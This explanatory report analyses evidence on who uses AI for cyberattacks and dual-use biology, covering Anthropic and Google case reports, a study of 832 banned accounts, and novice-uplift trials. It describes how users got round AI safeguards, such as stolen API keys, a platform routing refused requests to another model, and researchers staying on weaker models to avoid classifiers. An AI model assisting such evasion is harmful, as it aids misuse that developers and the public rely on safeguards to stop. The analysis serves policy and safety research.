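Anthropic investigated at least one convincing case each of a state-linked group, financially motivated criminals and a political activist using AI in cyber operations. These cases show that some members of each class can work this way, but not how many do, and they don't support claims about classes that Anthropic did not investigate. The cases also differ in how much the attackers automated. A person made each targeting decision in GTG-20006's operations, while some criminal operations ran for hours or days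 with very little supervision.

Anthropic also claims more broadly that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main difference between state-sponsored groups and smaller criminal ones. Its cases suggest that resources still matter, particularly after a break-in. GTG-1002 apparently had other teams ready to take over the access it gained. GTG-20006 had the time and expertise to study a stolen drone system for several days. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates immediately sought data they could sell or use for extortion, and needed little specialist knowledge to see its value.

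Fully autonomous attacks are not yet the norm, and the most sophisticated intrusions still require considerable human work, according to *L'AI porta il cyberconflitto a velocità macchina*, a summary of Microsoft's Digital Defense Report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. If so, groups with skilled staff keep an advantage in the hardest operations, even if AI has removed much of their advantage in routine ones.

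It can also be hard to tell from the available evidence which class an attacker belongs to. Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as an espionage operation run by Chinese-speaking operators who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations, examined foreign governments' networks and collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. But its members concentrated their hands-on attacks on victims in China, which is unusual for foreign espionage. Anthropic does not say that the state ran or sponsored them, so they may have been contractors, recruits in training or students building a reputation.

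Anthropic's investigators say that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. For example, GTG-10007's agents found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month, which investigators might once have taken as evidence of a well-funded state team. If they can no longer rely on such evidence, they will find it harder to assign new cases to any class.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

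The largest published study so far of attackers' use of AI is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out banned accounts with too little detail to classify what their users were doing. The researchers sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

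They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or possible impact. The researchers added these components instead of multiplying them, so an account could score highly even if one was absent. For example, someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would still get a substantial score. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry defenders and does not estimate the harm it caused.

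Most users were preparing for attacks. About 69% used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware. Only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between machines after getting into a network. Those 54 accounts averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. GTG-1002 scored 100 even though it used only 30 techniques, a number that dozens of medium-risk accounts matched. The researchers attribute its score to how it linked those techniques into an operation that could largely run itself.

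The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were increasingly using AI during live operations, and they saw more requests for work inside a victim's network, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The models also changed during the year. Because the risk score includes the model's contribution, a better model could raise it even if the same people made the same requests. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the use of AI became more worrying than that more dangerous people started using it.

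Guru and colleagues also tested whether more skilled attackers had higher risk scores. They first removed technical skill from the score so that they weren't partly comparing skill with itself. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. They conclude that the attackers who get the most help from AI are not necessarily the most technically sophisticated.

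That conclusion is reasonable, but how the researchers chose the accounts could have weakened the correlation. If Anthropic tends to record plenty of detail about users who are obviously skilled or for whom Claude did something alarming, unskilled users with unremarkable requests would rarely appear in the study. Leaving them out would make skill and risk seem less closely related than they are among all malicious users.

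A weak correlation also doesn't show that novices gain as much from AI as experts do. To show that, researchers would have to compare what each group could achieve with and without the model, but records from banned accounts only show what people did with it. The result does suggest that developers should not assume that unskilled users are harmless or that the most dangerous accounts belong to the most skilled attackers.

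Guru and colleagues do not say how many of the 832 accounts belonged to states, criminals or anyone else. Anthropic's September report lists the types of attacker but does not count them either. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, but that total includes scams, propaganda and government surveillance as well as hacking. CNA notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the operations it described in October 2026. It is therefore not possible to tell from these publications which type of attacker uses AI for hacking most.

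### Why some attackers are easier to see

State groups are easier to identify because security companies have tracked many of them by name for years. Investigators know their usual targets, methods and infrastructure, and can match these against activity on an AI service. In OpenAI's Chinese case, someone had reportedly used the same email address to register a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. An attacker with no known history may still get banned, but will probably remain an anonymous account in the AI company's records because investigators have nothing to match the activity against.

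The choice of which cases to publish also distorts the picture. Anthropic states that its September cases are not typical misuse and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. A case involving a foreign intelligence service is notable almost by definition, so it is more likely to be published than a teenager's request for a password-stealing program, even if thousands of others make the same request.

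The mix of attackers also varies greatly between publishers. Google's February edition names six state-backed groups that used Gemini and one financially motivated group that used another company's AI product. The cyber part of Anthropic's September report gives designations to six operations: three criminal, one state-linked, one by the lone activist, and GTG-10007. Reading only Google's edition would suggest that states dominate, while reading only Anthropic's report could suggest the opposite. The difference may reflect who uses each product, but it could equally come from what each team investigates and chooses to publish.

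Some biases hide state groups instead. Spies usually avoid alerting the victim so that they can keep their access for as long as possible, whereas extortionists have to contact the victim to get paid. Careful groups are also less likely than careless ones to appear in the record, and some may still be using AI undetected. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it disrupted several state-backed campaigns partly because the attackers made mistakes in concealing their activity.

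Some state groups may also go unseen because they use downloaded models, which developers cannot monitor. OpenAI notes that Chinese "cyber special operations", its term for covert influence and harassment campaigns, emphasise locally run Chinese models. State hackers have similar reasons to keep their work away from American companies, and governments can easily afford the hardware. Some criminals can afford it too, so the lack of monitoring does not necessarily hide more states than criminals. Microsoft estimates that downloadable models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks, according to Help Net Security. Attackers who want privacy therefore give up some capability, but many may accept such a short lag.

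Stolen access makes attackers harder to count. Businesses connect their programs to AI services using digital keys, and anyone who steals a key can use the service in the business's name. The activist behind GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and some suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys during attacks. The developer at first sees a legitimate customer, and one attacker may use many accounts, so even a complete count of banned accounts would not reliably show the number of attackers.

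### Numbers, prominence and severity

States probably make up a small minority of those who use AI for hacking. Criminals and amateurs far outnumber state operators, and most accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues were doing preparatory work that almost any attacker might need. This is an inference from the sort of activity observed, and a published count by type of attacker could overturn it.

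State-linked groups are much more prominent in the record than one would expect from their likely numbers. GTG-1002 became the standard example of AI-driven hacking, and most of the named cases in Google's reports involve state-backed groups. Criminal cases became more prominent during 2026, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and the criminals in Google's May report did work comparable in difficulty to that of state-linked groups.

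Severity is a separate matter. The following table shows what Anthropic reported about how many organisations each group targeted and how often it succeeded.

| Attacker | Organisations targeted | Reported successes |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese state-sponsored | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 | Mail taken from at least eight organisations, as well as other thefts |
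| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | About 50 | Three described |
| GTG-50029, lone activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No total | No total; one break-in exposed data from thousands of the victim's customers |

The activist, working alone, got into a third of the targets, apparently a higher rate than the state-sponsored team GTG-1002 managed. But political parties and small media organisations are probably easier to break into than technology companies and government agencies. The activist was also working at least several months later, when better models may have been available, so the higher rate does not show that the activist was the more skilled hacker.

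Of the groups in the table, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates affected the most people and businesses. GTG-20006 stole far fewer records, but the information it took about Ukrainian drones could lead to deaths if it helps Russia find or defeat them. Anthropic says that GTG-1002 took login details, system configurations and sensitive operational data, but it does not name the victims or say how the group used what it stole, so outsiders can hardly judge how serious that campaign was. Greater AI autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm, since Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of its most serious cases.

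These are also totals, and a safety argument depends on how much of the harm AI added. ShinyHunters was already known for very large thefts, so some of its suspected affiliates' victims would probably have lost their data anyway. GTG-20006 belongs to a tradition of Russian espionage that long predates chatbots. The activist did less total damage but may be the clearest case of added harm, since one person working alone would have struggled to build and run all of this without AI.

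## Why does concern about AI and biological weapons centre on novices?

AI let the lone activist behind GTG-50029 do the work of a team. The concern about biological weapons is that AI could similarly help a lone attacker, who might start a pandemic rather than leak records. This concern centres on novices because they greatly outnumber trained biologists and would gain the most from a model that could replace years of training.

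### The argument, step by step

Outside government programmes, very few people both want to cause mass deaths and have the skill to make a biological weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in a million wants to kill large numbers of strangers and one in 10,000 has the necessary skill. Among five billion adults, 5,000 would have the motive. If motive and skill are unrelated, the expected number who also have the skill is only 0.5. If AI raised the share of adults with enough skill to one in 100, that number would rise to 50 without any increase in the number of people with the motive.

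In the formula for added harm, the number of attempts per year by skilled individuals is low because few people have both the motive and the skill. But the two may be related. Long scientific training might put off violent or unstable people, which would make the overlap even smaller, but it also gives people access to dangerous materials. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory.

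The argument then assumes that lack of skill is what holds everyone else back. This assumption is about the chance of success without AI, which should be close to zero for a novice. But Bengio and colleagues report that some experts see other serious barriers, such as getting equipment and regulated materials. Better instructions are of little use to a novice who can't get the materials.

If AI can supply the missing skill, it raises the chance of success and so increases the bracketed difference in the formula. It may also lead to more attempts, because people who would have given up at the planning stage might go further.

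Finally, the argument depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. A contagious disease can keep killing long after the attack, whereas a toxin harms only the people it reaches. If a successful attack would kill a million people, raising the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds 100 expected deaths per attempt. Developers can therefore have good reason to base thresholds on people with basic training, even if nearly all of them would fail.

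These estimates must all refer to the same weapon. Evidence that AI helps amateurs make a simple toxin is a poor guide to their chance of starting a pandemic, which is much harder. Multiplying the uplift for the toxin by the deaths from a pandemic would greatly exaggerate the risk.

### A trial in a real laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work, as a co-author of the first large trial wrote for METR (2026).

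*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous biology.

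Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Five tasks together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

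The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three, compared with five who had only the internet, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
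| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. These forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate. They overestimated how well participants would do both with and without AI, but especially with it.

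So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

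After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help). They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

Modest gains on individual tasks can multiply across several tasks. If AI made each of three unrelated tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. But the researchers estimated that AI made success at the core sequence only 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That ratio would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to 8.7%, a gain of about two percentage points. The added-harm formula uses this difference, not the ratio.

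The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks and might use a better model. The success rates therefore don't measure an attacker's chance of making a weapon.

### Novices working at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains when novices did not have to work in a laboratory. The team came from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. The lead author is not the Zhang who proposed the taxonomy of attackers.

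The study had 57 participants. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one longer task each, under only one of these conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it. This is a large improvement, to about 3.4 times the accuracy without AI. The paper calls it "4.16× more accurate", but the interval it gives is for a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

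On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts without it. The models probably supplied much of the novices' knowledge, since models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The novices' higher score therefore does not mean they had become better virologists than the experts.

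AI did not help participants with one long virology task, on which they scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. The researchers had given every participant the most important scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the hardest part of the task, finding the right information. But they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is hard to interpret.

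This study and the laboratory trial can both be right because they tested different abilities. At a computer, a model can often produce the answer, and the user only has to accept it. In a laboratory, the user must carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both of their groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a physical technique by watching someone do it.

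However, AI did not always improve work that people could do on a screen. In the laboratory trial, for example, assembling DNA involved choosing the right genetic sequences and materials. Models often got these wrong, and participants with AI requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without it.

Both studies used models from 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the laboratory trial ended. Models have improved considerably since then, but no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models from 2026. The trial's estimate of 1.4 therefore applies to older models, and the figure for current models could be higher.

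Smaller trials have been inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe one developer's trial in which AI gave substantial help with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon, whereas earlier studies had mostly found little or no effect. Zhang and colleagues note that previous trials often had only eight to ten participants. Researchers also have to use harmless substitutes for the real work, partly because weapons research could break national laws or international treaties, so even a large trial would leave some doubt about how well its results applied to an actual weapon.

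### Knowledge that people learn by practice

The best-known objection to the novice argument is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, or skill learned by practice rather than reading. A cell biologist may see at a glance that a culture is unhealthy but struggle to explain how they can tell. If making a weapon requires many such skills, written advice from a chatbot may not help much.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the biological weapons scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined the Soviet and American weapons programmes, as well as smaller ones, and argued that documents and equipment were not enough to transfer expertise. Transferring it depended on people working together over a long time, in organisations that let them share what they had learned. Secrecy made this harder because it kept people apart and limited whom they could ask for help.

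Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect described earlier, is the standard example. It had plenty of money, and a man with graduate training in biology led its biological programme. In the early 1990s the sect repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but none of the attempts is known to have killed anyone. When it sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later found that the sect had released a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not normally cause disease.

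Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed former members of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and found that it had much more success with chemical weapons, which killed people, than with biological ones. If a wealthy group with trained staff failed, an amateur working alone would seem to have very little chance. But Aum was only one group and often made poor choices, so its failure does not show how likely a more careful group would be to succeed.

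People who take the AI risk seriously reply that a model can troubleshoot as well as provide information. Unlike a book, it can respond to a description or photograph of a particular failed experiment. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge and can give tailored advice through video and audio.

Such help is also available from models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. In his work on attacker profiles, Zhang cites OpenAI's tests of its downloadable model gpt-oss-120b on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time. The highest-scoring models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

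A knowledgeable adviser might have told Aum that its anthrax strain was unsuitable, but would have been less able to fix the group's secrecy or bad leadership. Whether modern AI would have changed the outcome depends on which of these problems mattered most, and that can't be tested.

The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher or AI. Some of these skills are evidently easier to learn than the objection suggests. But participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A model that troubleshoots very well in a test written by experts may not be much help to someone who does not know what to show it.

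People with some training may be better at using AI's help. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask precise questions and reject bad advice, which might explain why AI has been more useful to trained researchers than to the novices in their study. OpenAI has worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, to test how well a model can propose laboratory experiments, analyse the results and improve its ideas, with professionals available to catch its mistakes.

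AI may therefore give the greatest uplift to skilled individuals rather than novices, though Bengio and colleagues describe this as an open debate. Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) reports that researchers outside the United States have already used Claude to plan risky virus experiments. If skilled individuals do benefit most, there can still be a case for focusing on novices, but it rests on how many more of them there are rather than on any special benefit they get from AI.

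### RAND and the National Academies

In 2025 two American organisations published conclusions that seemed to conflict. In RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey argued that general-purpose chatbots could already accurately guide someone through making a known virus. They also thought that safety tests relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, since people can put much of the necessary knowledge into words.

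The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine were more reassuring in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. They concluded that AI tools could design some biological molecules, including toxins, but that no available tool could design an entirely new virus. They also found that researchers lacked the data to train one that could.

Much of the apparent disagreement between RAND and the National Academies arises because they studied different tools. RAND studied chatbots, which can explain existing methods to people who do not know them. The National Academies concentrated on specialised tools that scientists train on biological data to predict or design molecules. Chatbots mainly affect a less skilled attacker's chance of making a known weapon. Specialised design tools could increase the harm from each successful attack by letting an expert make a worse weapon. A chatbot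 could therefore be dangerous in the way RAND described even if no tool could design a new virus.

The National Academies still differ from Brent and McKelvey on how much the need for physical work protects against misuse. The National Academies emphasised that someone has to make and test a design in a laboratory, whereas Brent and McKelvey thought written guidance could overcome more of the difficulty. Brent and McKelvey based this on the quality of the chatbots' guidance, not on what novices managed to do with it. The later trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that, for models from 2025, there was a large gap between the quality of the guidance and what novices could do with it.

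RAND does not have a single position on the question either. In an earlier RAND experiment, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. They found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. That experiment used older models and tested only planning, so it does not directly contradict the later paper.

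The National Academies' conclusion is also dated. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have since used an AI model trained on biological data to generate a substantially modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria rather than people. AI agents can now operate some specialised tools for users, which weakens the distinction between the two kinds of AI. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey which found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Little research has examined whether easier access to these tools makes much difference to novices.

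### Who has tried to use AI for biological or toxin weapons?

Public evidence mostly shows people asking for information. A Wall Street Journal investigation found that hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about biological weapons and poisons after an update in the summer of 2025, according to Digi24's Romanian summary, *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT*. OpenAI employees said some of the answers were simple enough for a high-school biology student to follow.

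One user asked how to make ricin, a toxin found in castor beans, and mentioned killing their parents. Mediafax's *WSJ*, another summary of the investigation, reports that OpenAI banned this user and others but did not alert the authorities. Users made similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, though it was unclear whether they were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbots.

Hundreds of requests are a tiny fraction of the roughly 2.5 billion that ChatGPT receives each day, but even one serious attempt could matter. A request does not show whether someone had the materials or the persistence to go further, and neither summary reports that any of these users made or released a biological agent. The requests therefore show that some people are interested in such weapons, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating the number of attempts per year.

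Amateurs made toxins long before chatbots existed. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) describes a man in Ohio who made ricin and kept it in a coffee can, and another whose ricin was found in a Las Vegas hotel room in 2008 after he went to hospital with breathing problems. Because some untrained people could already make ricin, AI may improve a novice's chance of success less with ricin than with a weapon that is harder to make. Ricin also does not spread from person to person, so these cases cannot support the concern that novices could cause a pandemic.

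Some alleged uses of AI involve ordinary poisoning. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports on a California lawsuit in which a man claims that his wife used ChatGPT to plan to kill him and asked it about a poisonous plant. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Even if the claim is true, the plan targeted one person and did not involve a weapon capable of mass harm.

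The better-documented attacks involved explosives. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that a man researched explosives with a chatbot before bombing a fertility clinic in May 2025. Another man used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. These are only two cases, but they suggest that some people who want to commit violence will use AI for help with familiar weapons, even when it could also tell them about unfamiliar ones.

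Most people who want to kill have easier options than growing a dangerous virus, and AI may make those options easier too, which affects how many people will attempt a biological attack. The argument for focusing on novices applies most strongly to the few people who specifically want to cause a pandemic, because a bomb cannot cause one.

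## What is known about state-linked use of AI in dangerous biology?

The most detailed public evidence of people using AI for dangerous biology involves working scientists rather than novices. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also help someone develop a biological or toxin weapon. At least four of the five projects had some connection to a government.

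Public funding alone does not make these scientists state-linked, although The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* (2026) uses the term in its headline. The chikungunya team comes closest to being state-linked, because it planned to do its research at a military institute.

### The five cases

| Research | User | What Claude contributed | What the safeguards did |
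|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Civilian researchers planning work at a military institute | Nothing to the grant application; later, some editing | Blocked the requests about the application |
| Avian influenza | A researcher outside the US, apparently at a credible institution | Planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work on weak models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | An applicant for a grant at a state-associated laboratory | A complete application in about an hour | Let the work through |
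| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom molecules and software for optimising them | Let nearly all of it through |
| Bacterial and other toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Redesign of toxins on a computer, and progress reports | Let nearly all of it through |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier (a filter that checks for dangerous content) stopped someone from using Claude to write a grant application for gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Chikungunya spreads through mosquitoes and causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. Anthropic investigated further because it was worried about the military institute.

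Anthropic linked the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed other AI developers and government authorities, but the platform's operator was using Claude again within days. Such a short delay would be unlikely to deter people who have a salary and institutional support.

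Claude later helped edit the chikungunya team's research documents, and Anthropic infers from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The team may also have got help from another company's model, because the platform sent it the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic did not say which model this was or whether it answered (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*), so the total contribution from AI is unknown, although Claude's part was small.

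The avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher was studying how the virus adapts to mammals, which could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early if it arises naturally, or help someone create one. Related viruses kill about half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread easily from person to person. The plans were at a very early stage, though Anthropic thinks the research group probably had samples of the virus.

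The researcher did all of this work with two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block this kind of research. In February, Anthropic had described Sonnet 4 as its most capable model without the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic considers this help mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given.

Claude Opus 5, one of Anthropic's stronger models, drafted the orthopoxvirus applicant's entire grant application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plans and what to do if the experiments failed. The application concerned how these viruses escape the immune system, and it focused explicitly on weakening them, so the classifier did not intervene. A laboratory with high-containment facilities could presumably have written its own application. Claude saved time,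 but the case does not show that it enabled the laboratory to do anything it could not have done alone.

Gounder describes the aim as altering the viruses so they could better evade immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of what the application proposed. Her mistake is understandable, because Anthropic says the same knowledge would be equally useful for weakening or strengthening a virus.

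In the two toxin cases, Claude worked on the science itself. The venom researcher built a catalogue of molecules from several groups of venomous animals, then a system that generated improved versions. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also included paralysis-causing molecules related to toxins whose export many governments control.

The other toxin researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins on a computer and to write quarterly reports for a national research programme. The work also covered a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever. The researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the bacterial toxin and the viral protein vague in the reports. Anthropic reports no laboratory tests of the designs in either case, so it is unclear whether any would have worked.

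The classifier stopped one grant application and kept one researcher on weak models. It let through most or all of the work in the other three cases, and Anthropic banned those users only after finding them by other means. Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) and the headline of The Free Press Journal's article misleadingly suggest that Anthropic stopped these scientists.

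### The classifier's designed limit

Anthropic said its classifier let the toxin work through "by design". The company built the classifier to keep novices from getting information that would help them develop known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, whereas the toxin researchers were experts working on new compounds that could not spread from person to person.

The classifier applies to experts as well as novices, and it blocked professional virologists in the chikungunya case because their request concerned a subject it covers. The concern about novices affected only which subjects it covers. Those subjects did not include the kind of toxin research in these two cases, so a novice asking for the same help would probably have received it too.

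Anthropic had described this gap in its February Risk Report, which listed filters, monitoring, vetting and other protections against known chemical and biological weapons. For novel weapons, the report listed only continued monitoring of what Anthropic's models could do, and possible future filters. Anthropic considered this enough because it judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet help well-resourced teams make such weapons.

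Anthropic became less confident as its models improved. It launched Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses. None of the five biological cases involved Fable 5. The safeguards may have deterred these users, the users may have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or Anthropic may not have detected their use of it.

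If the classifier were extended to all toxin research and made strict enough to stop a weapons designer, it would also block much legitimate medical and scientific work. Several countries tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin, but doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines and muscle spasms. The CIA stockpiled saxitoxin, which comes from shellfish algae, for suicide and assassination in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists now use it to study how nerves send signals. Anthropic therefore argues that filters alone are not enough, and that developers need to know who is asking before they offer the most advanced biological help.

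A developer that bases its thresholds on catastrophic harm also has reason to give toxins lower priority, because they do not spread from person to person. But a government may want a weapon that kills only one person. According to the Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote*, European governments confirmed in February 2026 that a toxin derived from a poison dart frog had killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. That account does not mention AI, but the case suggests that state interest in toxins only partly overlaps with developers' concern about mass death.

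### Weapons work or ordinary science?

Anthropic does not claim that any of the five scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of their institutions and countries because identifying them or their laboratories could put them in danger, and it also withheld most of the scientific details. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company's concerns were justified.

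In an interview quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company could not tell whether anyone meant to turn the results of the chikungunya research into a weapon. He was worried because a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, considers that connection weak evidence. He told Gounder that the United States military also studies infectious diseases, because they threaten its troops. He added that all the research involved pathogens already circulating in parts of the world, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. This is a good objection to treating the two virus projects, on chikungunya and avian influenza, as weapons work, but it is less relevant to the toxin cases, where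 the researchers were designing new molecules.

Koblentz said that nobody could determine from Anthropic's account what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to examine each scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any separate evidence that the country had an active programme. Anthropic published almost none of this information, though it may have seen more.

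The scientists' efforts to conceal their location are weak evidence of what their research was for. Anthropic does not offer Claude in certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran, so any scientist there has to get around its restrictions to use it. If one in a hundred biologists in such a country works on weapons, and all hundred want to use Claude, then all hundred have to evade the restrictions. A biologist caught doing so would still have a one in a hundred chance of working on weapons.

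An unnamed expert in AI and biosecurity made a similar point to Gounder, saying the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers wanting the same help that American and European scientists already get. Koblentz accepts that concealment can be a sign of a weapons programme, but thinks these cases don't justify that conclusion.

The request to keep a toxin's identity vague in a progress report is harder to explain by the researcher's location, since using Claude does not require hiding the subject of the research from the report's readers. However, scientists often conceal unpublished work from rivals, and a funder may require confidentiality for commercial reasons. The request is more suspicious than the evasion of regional restrictions, but it is still far from evidence of a weapon.

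Scientists working for a state weapons programme may not know the purpose of their research. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of people who worked in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science. So neither a user's sincere explanation nor a complete record of what they typed can settle whether their research is for weapons.

In the conventional weapons cases in the same report, the purpose of the work was clear. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for missiles and rockets, test-fired a guided rocket, and returned within hours to ask why the test had failed. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions, built software for planning attacks on air defences and set its default targets in Taiwan. None of the five biological cases includes comparable evidence of purpose, such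 as work on a device for releasing an agent.

### How the cases came to light

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harmful use. Claude's role ranged from organising documents to substantial research assistance.

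This search is more representative than the five cases, which Anthropic chose as illustrations. It suggests that scientists at these institutions mostly use Claude for the same things as scientists elsewhere. But as Gounder notes, Anthropic did not say how many of the projects had potential for harmful use. It also gave no comparison with institutions in other countries. If a search of American or European universities found a similar share of risky research, the figure would reflect the nature of biological research more than these governments' intentions.

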